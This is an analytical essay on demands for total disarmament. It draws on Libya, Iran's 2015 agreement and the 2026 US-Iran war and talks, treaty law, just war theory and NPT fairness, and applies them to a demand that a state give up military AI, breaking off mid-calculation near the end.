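Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes without a war. He opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October the two governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges used to enrich uranium. In December Libya announced it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Within weeks, American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee, and international inspectors counted the chemical stocks and began to supervise their destruction.

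The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Western leaders and oil companies returned to Tripoli. But neither Washington nor London promised to keep Gaddafi in power. Gaddafi, for his part, had hidden some chemical shells, which the government that replaced him found and declared.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces were about to attack the rebel city of Benghazi when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air strikes continued until the rebels won, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. In the first days of the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, drew a similar lesson the same month.

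Defenders of the bargain reply that Gaddafi gave up no working deterrent. Most of his centrifuges were still in crates, and Libya was years from a bomb. He then had more than seven years of trade and respectability, and NATO intervened because of the uprising, not because he had disarmed. All of this is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a programme that was years from success in 2003 might have succeeded by 2011, and NATO would surely have thought harder before bombing a nuclear-armed state. But if Gaddafi had kept the programme, the United States might have attacked Libya long before then.

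Who is right hardly matters for later negotiations. A ruler considering disarmament will notice that the promises to Gaddafi covered sanctions and embassies but not his survival, and that the governments that made them helped overthrow him eight years later.

### Iran's ceilings of 2015

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share to 3% to 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for bombs. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran could enrich uranium within limits. Press reports describe what the United States demanded in February 2026.

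| Subject | 2015 agreement | Reported American demand, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Up to 3.67% for 15 years | None, with a possible medical exception |
| Enriched uranium | Up to 300 kg for 15 years | Iran hands over all of it to the United States |
| Sites | 5,060 centrifuges enriching at Natanz for 10 years, none at Fordow for 15 | Iran dismantles Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Duration | Limits for 10 to 15 years, some monitoring for up to 25 | Permanent |

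Under the 2015 agreement, the IAEA continuously monitored Iran's enrichment sites and could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a set procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

The limits on Iran's stock and on enrichment worked together. Iran could keep 300 kg of a uranium compound, which contained about 203 kg of uranium. At the enrichment limit of 3.67%, 7.4 kg of that was uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, so even if Iran had enriched its whole permitted stock further, it would have had less than a third of what it needed.

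The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its restrictions would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding the ceilings in 2019 and enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, about 35 times as much as the agreement's stockpile ceiling had allowed.

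The limits would have begun to expire by now, so they might not have kept Iran from a bomb permanently. But Iran's stockpile grew to this size only after the United States gave up a working limit to seek stricter terms.

### Geneva, February 2026

The two governments negotiated again in 2025 until June, when Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. They resumed talks in February 2026. After a round in Geneva on 17 February, an American official told reporters that Iran would bring detailed proposals within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Iran Hail Progress in Nuclear Talks After Trump Threats* (2026).

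Neither side published its terms for the next round, on 26 February. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* cites the Wall Street Journal on the American demands and the New York Times on Iran's offer. Under the reported offer, Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium. It would enrich only to 1.5%, for medical research, and would dilute its highly enriched uranium in phases, with IAEA inspectors checking every stage. The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours negotiated limits, had not seen the document but heard a similar description from officials. Its article *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* reports that enrichment would resume after several years to fuel planned research reactors.

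If these reports are right, the two sides were fairly close on the near future, when Iran would enrich little or nothing under either plan, but disagreed about what came afterwards. Uranium enriched to 1.5% is useless for a bomb, but a country that makes it keeps centrifuges, trained staff and a lawful reason to buy parts. Iran would have kept the means to return to higher enrichment, and Washington wanted to prevent that.

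Even the American position is uncertain in some details. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026), from a pro-Israel advocacy group in Washington, notes conflicting reports on whether Iran could have had a little enriched uranium for medical research. It also cites CNN's report that the American team expected Iran to propose suspending enrichment for a few years. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argued in *Reported U.S. Demands on Iran Fall Short of Eliminating Tehran’s Threat* (2026) that even a full ban on enrichment and the destruction of three sites would leave a threat. Trump also wanted Iran to cut back its long-range missiles and its support for armed groups. A state that gave up enrichment could therefore expect further demands.

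Oman's foreign minister, who mediated the talks, reported "significant progress" and announced technical talks in Vienna for the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Iranian state television reported the same day that Tehran would keep enriching uranium and would not send it abroad.

### The war and the June accord

Two days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked. They said they aimed to bring about regime change and hit Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The strikes killed Khamenei and, later, Ali Larijani, who had taken part in the nuclear negotiations. Iran fired at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of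 the world's oil. A conditional ceasefire began on 8 April, and five days later the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports.

The Arms Control Association partly blames Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, for the failure of the talks. It thinks he misunderstood Iran's programme and offers, which probably led Trump to believe Iran was not serious. This may be so, but better technical advice would not have removed the disagreement over zero enrichment.

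On 17 June the two governments concluded the Islamabad Memorandum, an interim accord with 14 paragraphs. Its terms are much better established than those of February, because both sides released a text. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) reproduces the version that an American official read to reporters. Its main terms were these:

- Each side would end military operations permanently and refrain from threatening or attacking the other.
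- The United States would lift its blockade within 30 days, allow Iranian oil sales at once and release frozen funds.
- Iran would do its best to let merchant ships through the strait, free of charge for 60 days.
- Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two sides would agree on how to dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision.
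- They would discuss enrichment in talks on a final deal, which they hoped to finish in 60 days. Until then Iran's nuclear programme would stay as it was.

Iran's version, given in Sio (2026), *Iran releases 14-point draft agreement outlining US deal*, matches the American text on the uranium and on enrichment. In its English wording, Iran promises not to "produce" nuclear weapons, while the American text uses "develop". Read strictly, "develop" would also rule out design work, though the difference may come only from translation.

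The memorandum did not contain the February demand. It left the question of enrichment open and let the uranium stay in Iran. Its one firm term on the stockpile, dilution under supervision, resembled what Iran had reportedly offered before the war. A few days earlier, an American official had described a more ambitious deal, with sanctions relief tied to strict verification, according to Times of Oman's *Iran committing indefinitely to never procure or develop nuclear weapons* (2026). In the published text, the permission to sell oil came first and did not depend on any inspection.

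Negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June and set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes. Trump had already threatened to resume attacks if no deal followed. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* calls this threat an apparent violation.

The accord broke down over shipping before any nuclear promises could be tested. Iran claimed authority over the strait, whose future administration the accord had left to later talks. On 8 July Iran attacked commercial vessels there and fighting resumed. A week later Washington restored the blockade. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports accusations that hardliners in Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also attacked ships after earlier understandings, which raised doubts about whether the diplomats could make binding promises on behalf of the armed forces.

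### Deadlock over uranium and guarantees

There were no talks at the end of August, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). In September, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met Witkoff in New York and proposed carrying out the June steps within a week and then starting nuclear negotiations. Trump refused to lift the blockade first. Both governments wanted a deal, but neither would give up its main means of pressure, the blockade for Washington and the strait for Tehran, before receiving something concrete.

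In November, Iran and the United States were still arguing about who should make concessions first. Khaleej Times' *What are Iran's seven conditions for ending war with US?* (2026) lists the terms that Iranian officials have called non-negotiable, though Iran has not published an official list. They include an end to the blockade and sanctions, the release of frozen funds, compensation and an assurance that the United States will not attack again. Washington wants nuclear concessions before it grants much relief. Early that month, an Iranian official said Tehran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met the seven conditions. He gave no details.

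Araghchi has publicly confirmed one nuclear term. In November he told an Iranian newspaper that keeping the highly enriched uranium in the country was a red line, but that a "fair solution" was possible. Iranian officials have mentioned diluting it under the IAEA. Trump answered on 20 November that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him. Free Press Journal's *US-Iran Peace Deal Framework Proposes Uranium Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening* (2026) described a draft compromise under which Iran would transfer or dilute the uranium and China might act as guarantor, but neither government has confirmed it.

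Dilution would slow a return to weapons but not make it impossible. If Iran mixed the whole stock with natural uranium down to 3.67%, it would have nearly nine tonnes of material, containing slightly more uranium-235 than before. Enriching that material to 90% would take far more centrifuge work, and Iran has lost much of its known enrichment facilities to bombing. Removing the stock would be safer for Washington, but Iran would lose a bargaining chip and a hedge.

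An assurance against attack is harder to write down. The June text contained one, and it lasted three weeks. On 1 November Trump said he still needed to "take care of" one or two targets. Late in the month he said that if the United States acted, it would certainly strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site, although Washington had seen no real activity there, as Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي* reported. Iran has suffered major attacks twice during negotiations, in June 2025 and February 2026. It has also broken the calm by attacking ships, so each side can cite recent evidence that the other's promises are unreliable.

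The strikes also left the IAEA with much less information than before. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet's Persian text of the agency's November report, describes how inspections lapsed. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began in June 2025 and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July. An agreement in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume, but Iran declared it void in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

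Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026, but not the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency therefore can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak points out that this is not evidence that Iran has done so. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran, like Iraq in the 1990s, has reason to fear that a precise account of what survived would serve as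 a list of targets.

As of 1 December, Qatar was still passing messages between the United States and Iran, and the standoff in the strait continued, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Nine months of war, blockade and talks have badly damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran has not agreed to zero enrichment and inspectors have not verified an account of its uranium.

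### What such cases can show

Governments usually make total demands of states they have defeated or believe they can coerce, so past cases are weak evidence of how an equal would respond. Suppose that such demands would succeed against 60% of weak states and 5% of strong ones. If governments made them only of weak states, the recorded success rate would be 60%, and anyone who applied that rate to a strong rival such as China would greatly overestimate the chance of success. Of the five countries here, only Germany and Japan were great powers, and the Allies disarmed both after defeating them.

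A different bias makes total demands look worse than they are. States that yield to quiet pressure rarely become famous cases. Working largely in private, the United States persuaded South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s to abandon work towards nuclear weapons. The governments that face public demands therefore tend to be those most determined to refuse. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, so they could give up the work without facing their enemies alone.

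The cases are so few, and each has so many causes, that percentages would mean little, so the sequence of events is more useful. Iraq, Libya and Iran under the 2015 agreement each gave up a great deal, and inspectors confirmed much of it. In each case the stronger side later attacked, intervened or walked away, for reasons partly unrelated to compliance. This does not show that disarmament caused the attacks. But a government facing a demand for total disarmament today can cite three recent examples in which compliance did not bring lasting safety, and the demanding side would have to offer something those bargains lacked. West Germany and Japan, the best counterexamples, had alliances with the United States.

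### How AI differs from uranium

The Iranian case is also easier than military AI in most technical respects. A state can enrich uranium only slowly, in specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh the material, seal it and measure its enrichment. Even after losing access, the IAEA could still put the amount in question at 440.9 kg. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chips in any country or the copies of a model's weights.

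Iran could also compromise by diluting its uranium, keeping it as reactor fuel and letting inspectors confirm the result. Retraining a model to make it worse at military tasks would give much less assurance, since inspectors still couldn't rule out hidden copies of the original. Iraq had trouble proving that it had destroyed missiles in 1991 even though inspectors could dig up the fragments, and deleted weights leave no fragments.

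Chips are more like uranium than model weights are, since a state needs factories to make them and can't copy them. But uranium-235 hidden today will be just as usable in fifty years, so the missing Iranian stock could trouble Iran's neighbours for generations. Hidden chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a rival that kept advancing might worry about them less after five years. Under a permanent ban on new chips, though, the rival would lose that advantage, because the old chips would remain the best anyone had.

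Civilians also need domestic enrichment less than they need the chips and models behind military AI. Iran can buy reactor fuel abroad, so with zero enrichment it would lose pride, independence and a route to a bomb, but little electricity. A country that gave up those chips and models would lose far more. Yet Iran has fought a war and endured a blockade without agreeing even to zero enrichment.

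## When a disarmament condition is legitimate

In December 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an international bank of reactor fuel, meant to let countries run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium themselves. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Tannenwald, 2013) recounts that Iran's ambassador called the plan "nuclear apartheid". A government that complains like this may mean that a demand breaks international law, that nobody has the moral right to make it, or that its terms are unfair to the country that has to comply.

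The legal force, moral justification and fairness of a disarmament condition need to be judged separately. A state that signs a disarmament treaty to escape a trade embargo generally has a legal duty to keep it, even if the terms are grossly one-sided. A country that has just repelled an invasion may be morally entitled to disarm the invader, even if the invader's government never accepts the terms as fair. Fairness still matters in practice, because a state that resents an agreement has more reason to evade it.

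### Force and the law of treaties

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1986 that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A government can therefore make a rival's disarmament a legal duty only with the rival's consent or an order from the UN Security Council, whose decisions every UN member has agreed to carry out. The government may lawfully ask the rival to consent to any amount of disarmament.

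The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. So a government that threatens in peacetime to bomb a rival's data centres unless the rival gives up military AI breaks the Charter, even if it never carries out the threat.

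Two articles of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply if the rival gives in and signs. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the negotiator, for example with harm to their family. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side procured it by threatening or using force against the other country in violation of the UN Charter's principles. In March 1939 Hitler and Göring threatened to bomb Prague until the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, who was old and ill, signed his country over to Germany. Lawyers use the episode to illustrate both kinds of coercion.

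Article 52 does not void every treaty that follows fighting, or few peace treaties would be valid. A state that lawfully defends itself may make its attacker sign terms that the attacker would otherwise have refused. But self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate. If a defender fought on for years after repelling the attack, solely to impose total disarmament, the resulting treaty could be void.

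Article 75 preserves any treaty obligation that an aggressor incurs through measures taken under the Charter in response to its aggression. The aggressor therefore can't use Article 52 to escape such an obligation. But Article 75 does not itself authorise anyone to impose disarmament, and a government's accusation is not enough to make its rival an aggressor.

The rules on void treaties are harsh on the side that used force. A state coerced by force can challenge the treaty even after carrying on as though it were valid, whereas a state that does so after discovering fraud loses that right. The whole treaty is void, including any clauses the coercing side wanted to save, and the coerced state may ask the other side to restore the earlier position as far as possible. Suppose a state surrenders 100,000 chips under threat of an unlawful missile attack and then complies for ten years. A new government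 could still call the treaty void and ask for the chips back, so the demanding side could never rely on the treaty alone.

A court might not settle the argument. Under the convention, a state that claims coercion notifies the other parties and usually waits three months. If another party objects and they can't resolve the dispute within a year, either may start conciliation, which produces only recommendations. This procedure would not automatically apply between the United States and China, because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The ban on treaties procured by force still applies to both countries as customary law.

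It is less clear whether a threat of sabotage by hacking would void a treaty. Many governments treat a cyberattack as force if the damage is comparable to that of a conventional attack. An attack that set a data centre on fire would probably count as force. One that secretly corrupted a training run might not, although it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

### Economic pressure and chip controls

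Article 52 mentions only force. At the conference that drafted the convention, 19 states proposed adding economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this could cast doubt on a great many treaties, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in treaty-making, which it attached to its final act.

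The International Court of Justice also took a narrow view of economic coercion in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had cut off aid, reduced its purchases of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo. The court did not consider these measures a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but it found that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. Economic pressure can therefore be unlawful if a state has promised not to use it.

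American chip controls are therefore unlikely to count as coercion under Article 52. If China signed an agreement on military AI to get the controls lifted, the agreement would probably be valid. The controls might still break trade law. China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the organisation's rules contain an exception for national security, and governments disagree about how far it extends. If China won, the United States would have to change its controls, but a treaty China had signed to get them lifted would remain in force.

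A blockade is legally different from an embargo. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports with armed forces. If the American blockade of Iran is unlawful, Iran could later challenge an agreement it signed to end the blockade. It could not make that argument if the United States had merely refused to trade.

The law thus depends more on the kind of pressure than on how much harm it does, even though an embargo can kill more people than a small air raid. There is a reasonable argument for this distinction. Governments constantly use trade as leverage, and if that voided treaties, few governments could rely on any agreement with a weaker country. But this argument is about legal certainty, and it does not morally justify impoverishing a country until it disarms.

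### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council can make disarmament compulsory without a treaty. Under the Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and can then order sanctions or authorise force. The state need not have attacked anyone. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in a complete, verifiable and irreversible manner.

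The Security Council does not need a state's consent to order it to disarm, so Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not prevent such an order. Because the UN Charter does not restrict this power to particular weapons, the Council could presumably order a state to give up military AI, though it has never done so. The Charter also asks the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments in general, but the Council can only submit those plans to UN members for their agreement.

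In practice, the veto limits this power. An order needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. None of the five would let the Council disarm it, so the Council could act against a minor military AI power but not against either of the leading ones. Its orders can also fail, as when North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the Council ordered it to stop in 2006.

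### War aims and the rights of the defeated

Moral arguments about disarmament mostly come from just war theory, which covers when a state may fight, how, and for what ends. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, describes the standard view that aggression disrupts a settled arrangement of states and borders, and that a just war restores it. In his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argued that even an enemy nation has a right to exist and, except in extreme cases, to govern itself. A defender may seek reasonable security against another attack, but may not remake the enemy's society.

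For this reason Walzer criticised the American demand that Japan surrender unconditionally in 1945. He thought that the United States should have been willing to negotiate, and that insisting on complete victory could not justify the atomic bombings. He accepted the same demand for Nazi Germany because he believed its crimes threatened the values that national independence exists to protect. Brian Orend, a Canadian philosopher, denies that morality ever requires unconditional surrender, even for Nazi Germany.

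A demand for total disarmament is less severe than a demand for unconditional surrender because it leaves the defeated government in office. But a state with no means of defence may have to accept whatever the victor demands next. Walzer's objection to unconditional surrender therefore applies in part, especially if the victor keeps the same kinds of weapons it made the other side give up.

Bass's *Jus Post Bellum* (2004) summarises five principles from Orend's earlier work. A victor should stop once it has largely achieved its just aims, avoid revenge and collective punishment, work with a legitimate local authority that respects human rights, and keep its terms proportionate. Orend's *Justice after War* (2002) applies his account of just endings to wars including those in the Persian Gulf, Bosnia and Kosovo. He allows a victor to disarm an aggressor as part of reforming it, if the reforms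 are proportionate to how bad the regime was.

Bass reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He presumes that victors should not reshape a defeated country, because they are tempted to do it for their own profit or power. Preventing another unjust war can still justify some demilitarisation and arms control. Victors usually don't need to transform the enemy's politics, because the war has already worn down its forces. He makes an exception for genocidal regimes, which he thinks victors have a duty to replace. Bass also repeats a warning from realist scholars that a state seeking perfect security will frighten others and make itself less safe.

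Suppose a country invades its neighbour with swarms of autonomous drones and loses. Bass's standard would probably permit a ban on such drones and inspections to enforce it. A ban on software that finds landmines or intercepts incoming missiles would be harder to justify, since these systems would do little to help the country invade again. A demand covering the country's advanced civilian models would be the hardest to defend, even though its army could adapt them within days.

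In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, proposed to stop Germany from fighting again by stripping it of heavy industry and making it mainly agricultural. Bass considers the Morgenthau Plan wrong even as a response to Nazi Germany. Depriving a country of modern AI because soldiers might use it would do similar damage to civilians. The victor may therefore be unable to prevent a quick return to military AI without imposing a ban so wide that it harms civilians unjustly.

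Disarmament is easier to defend as protection for the victim than as punishment the aggressor deserves. In *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum*, Lazar rejects the common view that punishing leaders and war criminals should be a priority even without legitimate multilateral institutions. His doubt is more serious when the penalty falls on a whole population. Defending disarmament as protection limits it to what the victim's safety requires.

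In peacetime there is no aggressor to disarm. Walzer allows a state to strike first only if an enemy clearly intends to attack, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A rival does not meet any of these conditions just by training a powerful model. Other states may be wise to fear the model, but that fear alone does not give them the right to use force.

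### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the closest precedent for letting some states keep a military technology while others renounce it. It recognises the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear powers. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and promises help with it, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

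Tannenwald, an American political scientist, defines fairness as treating like cases alike. The NPT looks unfair by that standard because it gives countries different rights depending on whether they already had the bomb. She argues that states can accept unequal obligations if there is a principled reason for them. For the NPT, she writes, the reason was that the inequality had to end eventually, even if the end was far away. Many countries without nuclear weapons now think the nuclear powers use the treaty to keep things as they are.

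An unequal agreement on military AI would probably provoke the same complaints. The table sets Tannenwald's four grievances beside their likely counterparts.

| Complaint about the NPT | Counterpart in an unequal AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Some states have nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, while the rest must rely on law and restraint | The disarmed state depends on the restraint of states that keep military AI |
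| An agency checks that states don't acquire weapons, but no equivalent body monitors disarmament | Inspectors search for hidden chips, but nobody checks whether the leading state is reducing its own systems |
| Inspections are compulsory for states without weapons and voluntary for the nuclear powers | Only the disarmed state has to open its data centres |
| Suppliers increasingly discourage civilian enrichment | Suppliers keep narrowing the range of chips and models they regard as civilian |

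The last complaint is especially relevant to a dual-use technology. Because uranium enrichment can also lead to a bomb, Washington persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give it up permanently in a 2009 agreement. American officials were later suspicious of South Korea's wish to enrich, although Japan, another American ally, already did so. Washington saw these as sensible precautions, but to many countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons, it looked as though rich countries were now asking them to renounce enrichment too. A state that accepted limits on military AI in exchange for civilian models could likewise be asked to give up one of those models if the suppliers discovered that it was good at hacking.

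The nuclear powers have also made exceptions for friendly states. Under an agreement that Tannenwald criticises, the United States opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. India had to place its civilian facilities under inspection but could keep and enlarge its arsenal. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. It then cited the unequal treatment as a reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear explosive material.

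### Does unfairness change what states do?

Sceptics doubt that such complaints have much effect. *Haves and Have Nots*, a Hudson Institute essay by the former American official Christopher Ford, notes that governments argue about nuclear weapons in more moral terms than they do about other technologies that only some states possess. Conservative critics in Tannenwald's account see talk of injustice as an excuse. They say that countries seek the bomb for security, and that India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted one however the nuclear powers behaved.

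Tannenwald replies that many of the countries making the complaint have no plans to build nuclear weapons, so they don't need an excuse. But they have withheld help by resisting stricter inspections and tougher rules on leaving the treaty, and they have shown less concern about Iranian and North Korean violations than Washington would like. She concedes that security and commercial interests may explain some of this resistance, and that the treaty has survived decades of complaint. Her argument is therefore better evidence that unfairness makes an agreement hard to strengthen than that it makes one collapse.

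Harald Müller, a German political scientist, supports her on different grounds. In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), he argues that research in fields from anthropology to experimental economics shows that people care about justice as well as gain. In a common experiment, one person proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. People often refuse very small shares. If each player in Fearon's $100 example rejected any offer below $45 as unfair, the range of possible deals would shrink from $31–69 to $45–55. Governments may be more calculating than laboratory volunteers, but they also have to defend a deal to their own public.

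The NPT review conference of April and May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document, offers mixed evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this wording and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the main cause of the failure.

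The familiar complaint also came up in 2026. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, despite their quarrels. Six countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Ireland, said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. But this resentment did not decide the outcome, and the 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The 2015 failure fits Tannenwald's argument better, since the dispute was over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, where Israel's arsenal has long been the main grievance.

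Even if the NPT is unfair, this does not entitle every country to nuclear weapons. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass (2020) rejects the argument that a country may have the bomb because others do. He argues that one person's wrongdoing does not justify another's, and that decent societies restrict dangerous things, for example by letting only licensed doctors prescribe morphine. He also asks whether a nuclear arsenal is worth having, since it may invite destruction. Bass does not directly answer Tannenwald, who argues that the inequality discourages cooperation, not that it justifies proliferation. He also thinks the case against new nuclear powers obliges the existing ones to work towards disarmament.

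His doubts about the value of an arsenal apply less well to military AI, because a country that gave it up could also lose its advanced civilian models. That country would have a stronger claim to compensation than one that renounces nuclear weapons.

Equal terms avoid the complaint, but a rule that is fair to all the states it covers can still leave out those with the most to give up. In 2017, 122 states endorsed a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) called equality a foundation of that treaty's claim to legitimacy and the feature that distinguishes it from the NPT. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

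### One demand in three settings

Whether it is legitimate to demand that a state end all its military AI depends on who makes the demand and what they offer.

| Setting | Lawful? | Morally permissible? | Fair to the state that complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Security Council orders it after aggression | Yes | Only as far as preventing another attack requires | Partly, if other aggressors would face the same order |
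| A leading AI state demands it in peacetime and keeps its own systems | Yes as a request, no if backed by a threat of force | A request is, but using force is not without an imminent threat | No |
| A coalition offers shared benefits and equal inspection | Yes, if the state consents without a threat of force | Yes, if the state can reasonably refuse | Yes, if the coalition's members accept comparable limits |

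In the first setting, the Council settles the legal question by finding an act of aggression and adopting the order. The moral question depends on whether the state really was the aggressor and whether narrower limits would have been enough. If it attacked with tanks and artillery, a ban on all its military AI might do little to prevent another war. If AI allowed it to disable its neighbour's defences in an hour, a wide ban would be easier to justify. The state would also need some way to stay safe, such as permission to keep defensive systems or a credible security guarantee from others.

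When the UN Security Council orders an aggressor to disarm, the country's people might eventually accept the terms as fair if they could expect the Council to treat any other aggressor the same way. The veto makes this hard to believe, since a permanent member could commit the same aggression and block any order to disarm. The Council could improve the terms by saying exactly what would end the sanctions and then keeping its word, which several members were unwilling to do for Iraq in the 1990s.

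A demand for complete disarmament is hardest to defend in peacetime. A leading AI state may lawfully make the demand and, within the limits of trade law, refuse to sell chips, but it may not threaten missile strikes. To justify the demand morally, it would need to show that the rival's systems posed a grave and imminent danger, that nothing less than complete disarmament would remove it, and that its own systems posed no comparable danger to the rival. Strategic arguments for the demand mostly address the danger from the rival's systems and do little to show that the leading state's own systems are not as dangerous to the rival.

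The leading state would be licensing itself to keep military AI. That weakens the comparison supporters might draw with doctors, who may prescribe morphine when others may not, because an outside body licenses doctors and can take the licence away. Unlike the NPT, the demand would give the rival no promise that the leader would eventually disarm, and it would reduce the rival's access to civilian technology instead of increasing it. A leader that accepted inspection, limited its own forces and fixed a date for ending the inequality would have a much better case, though it would no longer be making the same demand.

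The "equal inspection" in the coalition's offer could still leave countries with unequal obligations. Inspectors could visit every country equally often, but check that one had no military AI and that the others were only following their own looser rules. The offer would be fair if the coalition's members gave up the same systems. It could also be fair if they kept some for a fixed period and had a good reason, such as defending the states that had disarmed.

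The benefits also have to be protected from a coalition decision to stop sharing them. Several independent suppliers, or a store of chips outside the coalition's control, would make the promise to share them more reliable, much as the nuclear fuel bank was meant to protect countries from having their supply cut off for political reasons. States that comply should also help decide which uses count as military. Otherwise the coalition could redefine military use, as nuclear suppliers redefined civilian enrichment.

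The state must also have a real option to refuse. Suppose a state has unrestricted access to $10 billion worth of chips a year. A coalition cuts off the supply, then offers to restore half of it in return for disarmament. Accepting would give the state $5 billion more in chips each year than it had just before the offer, but $5 billion less than it had before the cut-off, and it would lose its military AI. The treaty would be legally valid whichever comparison is used, but the state would have good reason to regard the offer as a threat, unless the coalition had cut off the chips in response to some earlier wrong.

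### Can the danger of catastrophe override fairness?

A supporter of an unequal ban may say that fairness matters less than preventing a war or an AI that escapes control. Bass makes this point about nuclear weapons by imagining that the United States and the Soviet Union had denied other countries the bomb for openly racist reasons, then destroyed each other in 1962. People in those countries would be far more relieved to be alive than angry at the insult. It is hard to insist on a fair agreement if only an unfair one would save millions of lives.

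The objection succeeds only if the unfair agreement is in fact safer. An example with invented numbers shows how it might not be. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without an agreement, 2% if one state disarms completely and complies, and 3% if both sides accept equal limits and comply. The unequal agreement is safer once it exists. But if the weaker state has a 20% chance of accepting and keeping it, compared with 60% for equal limits, the overall risks are:

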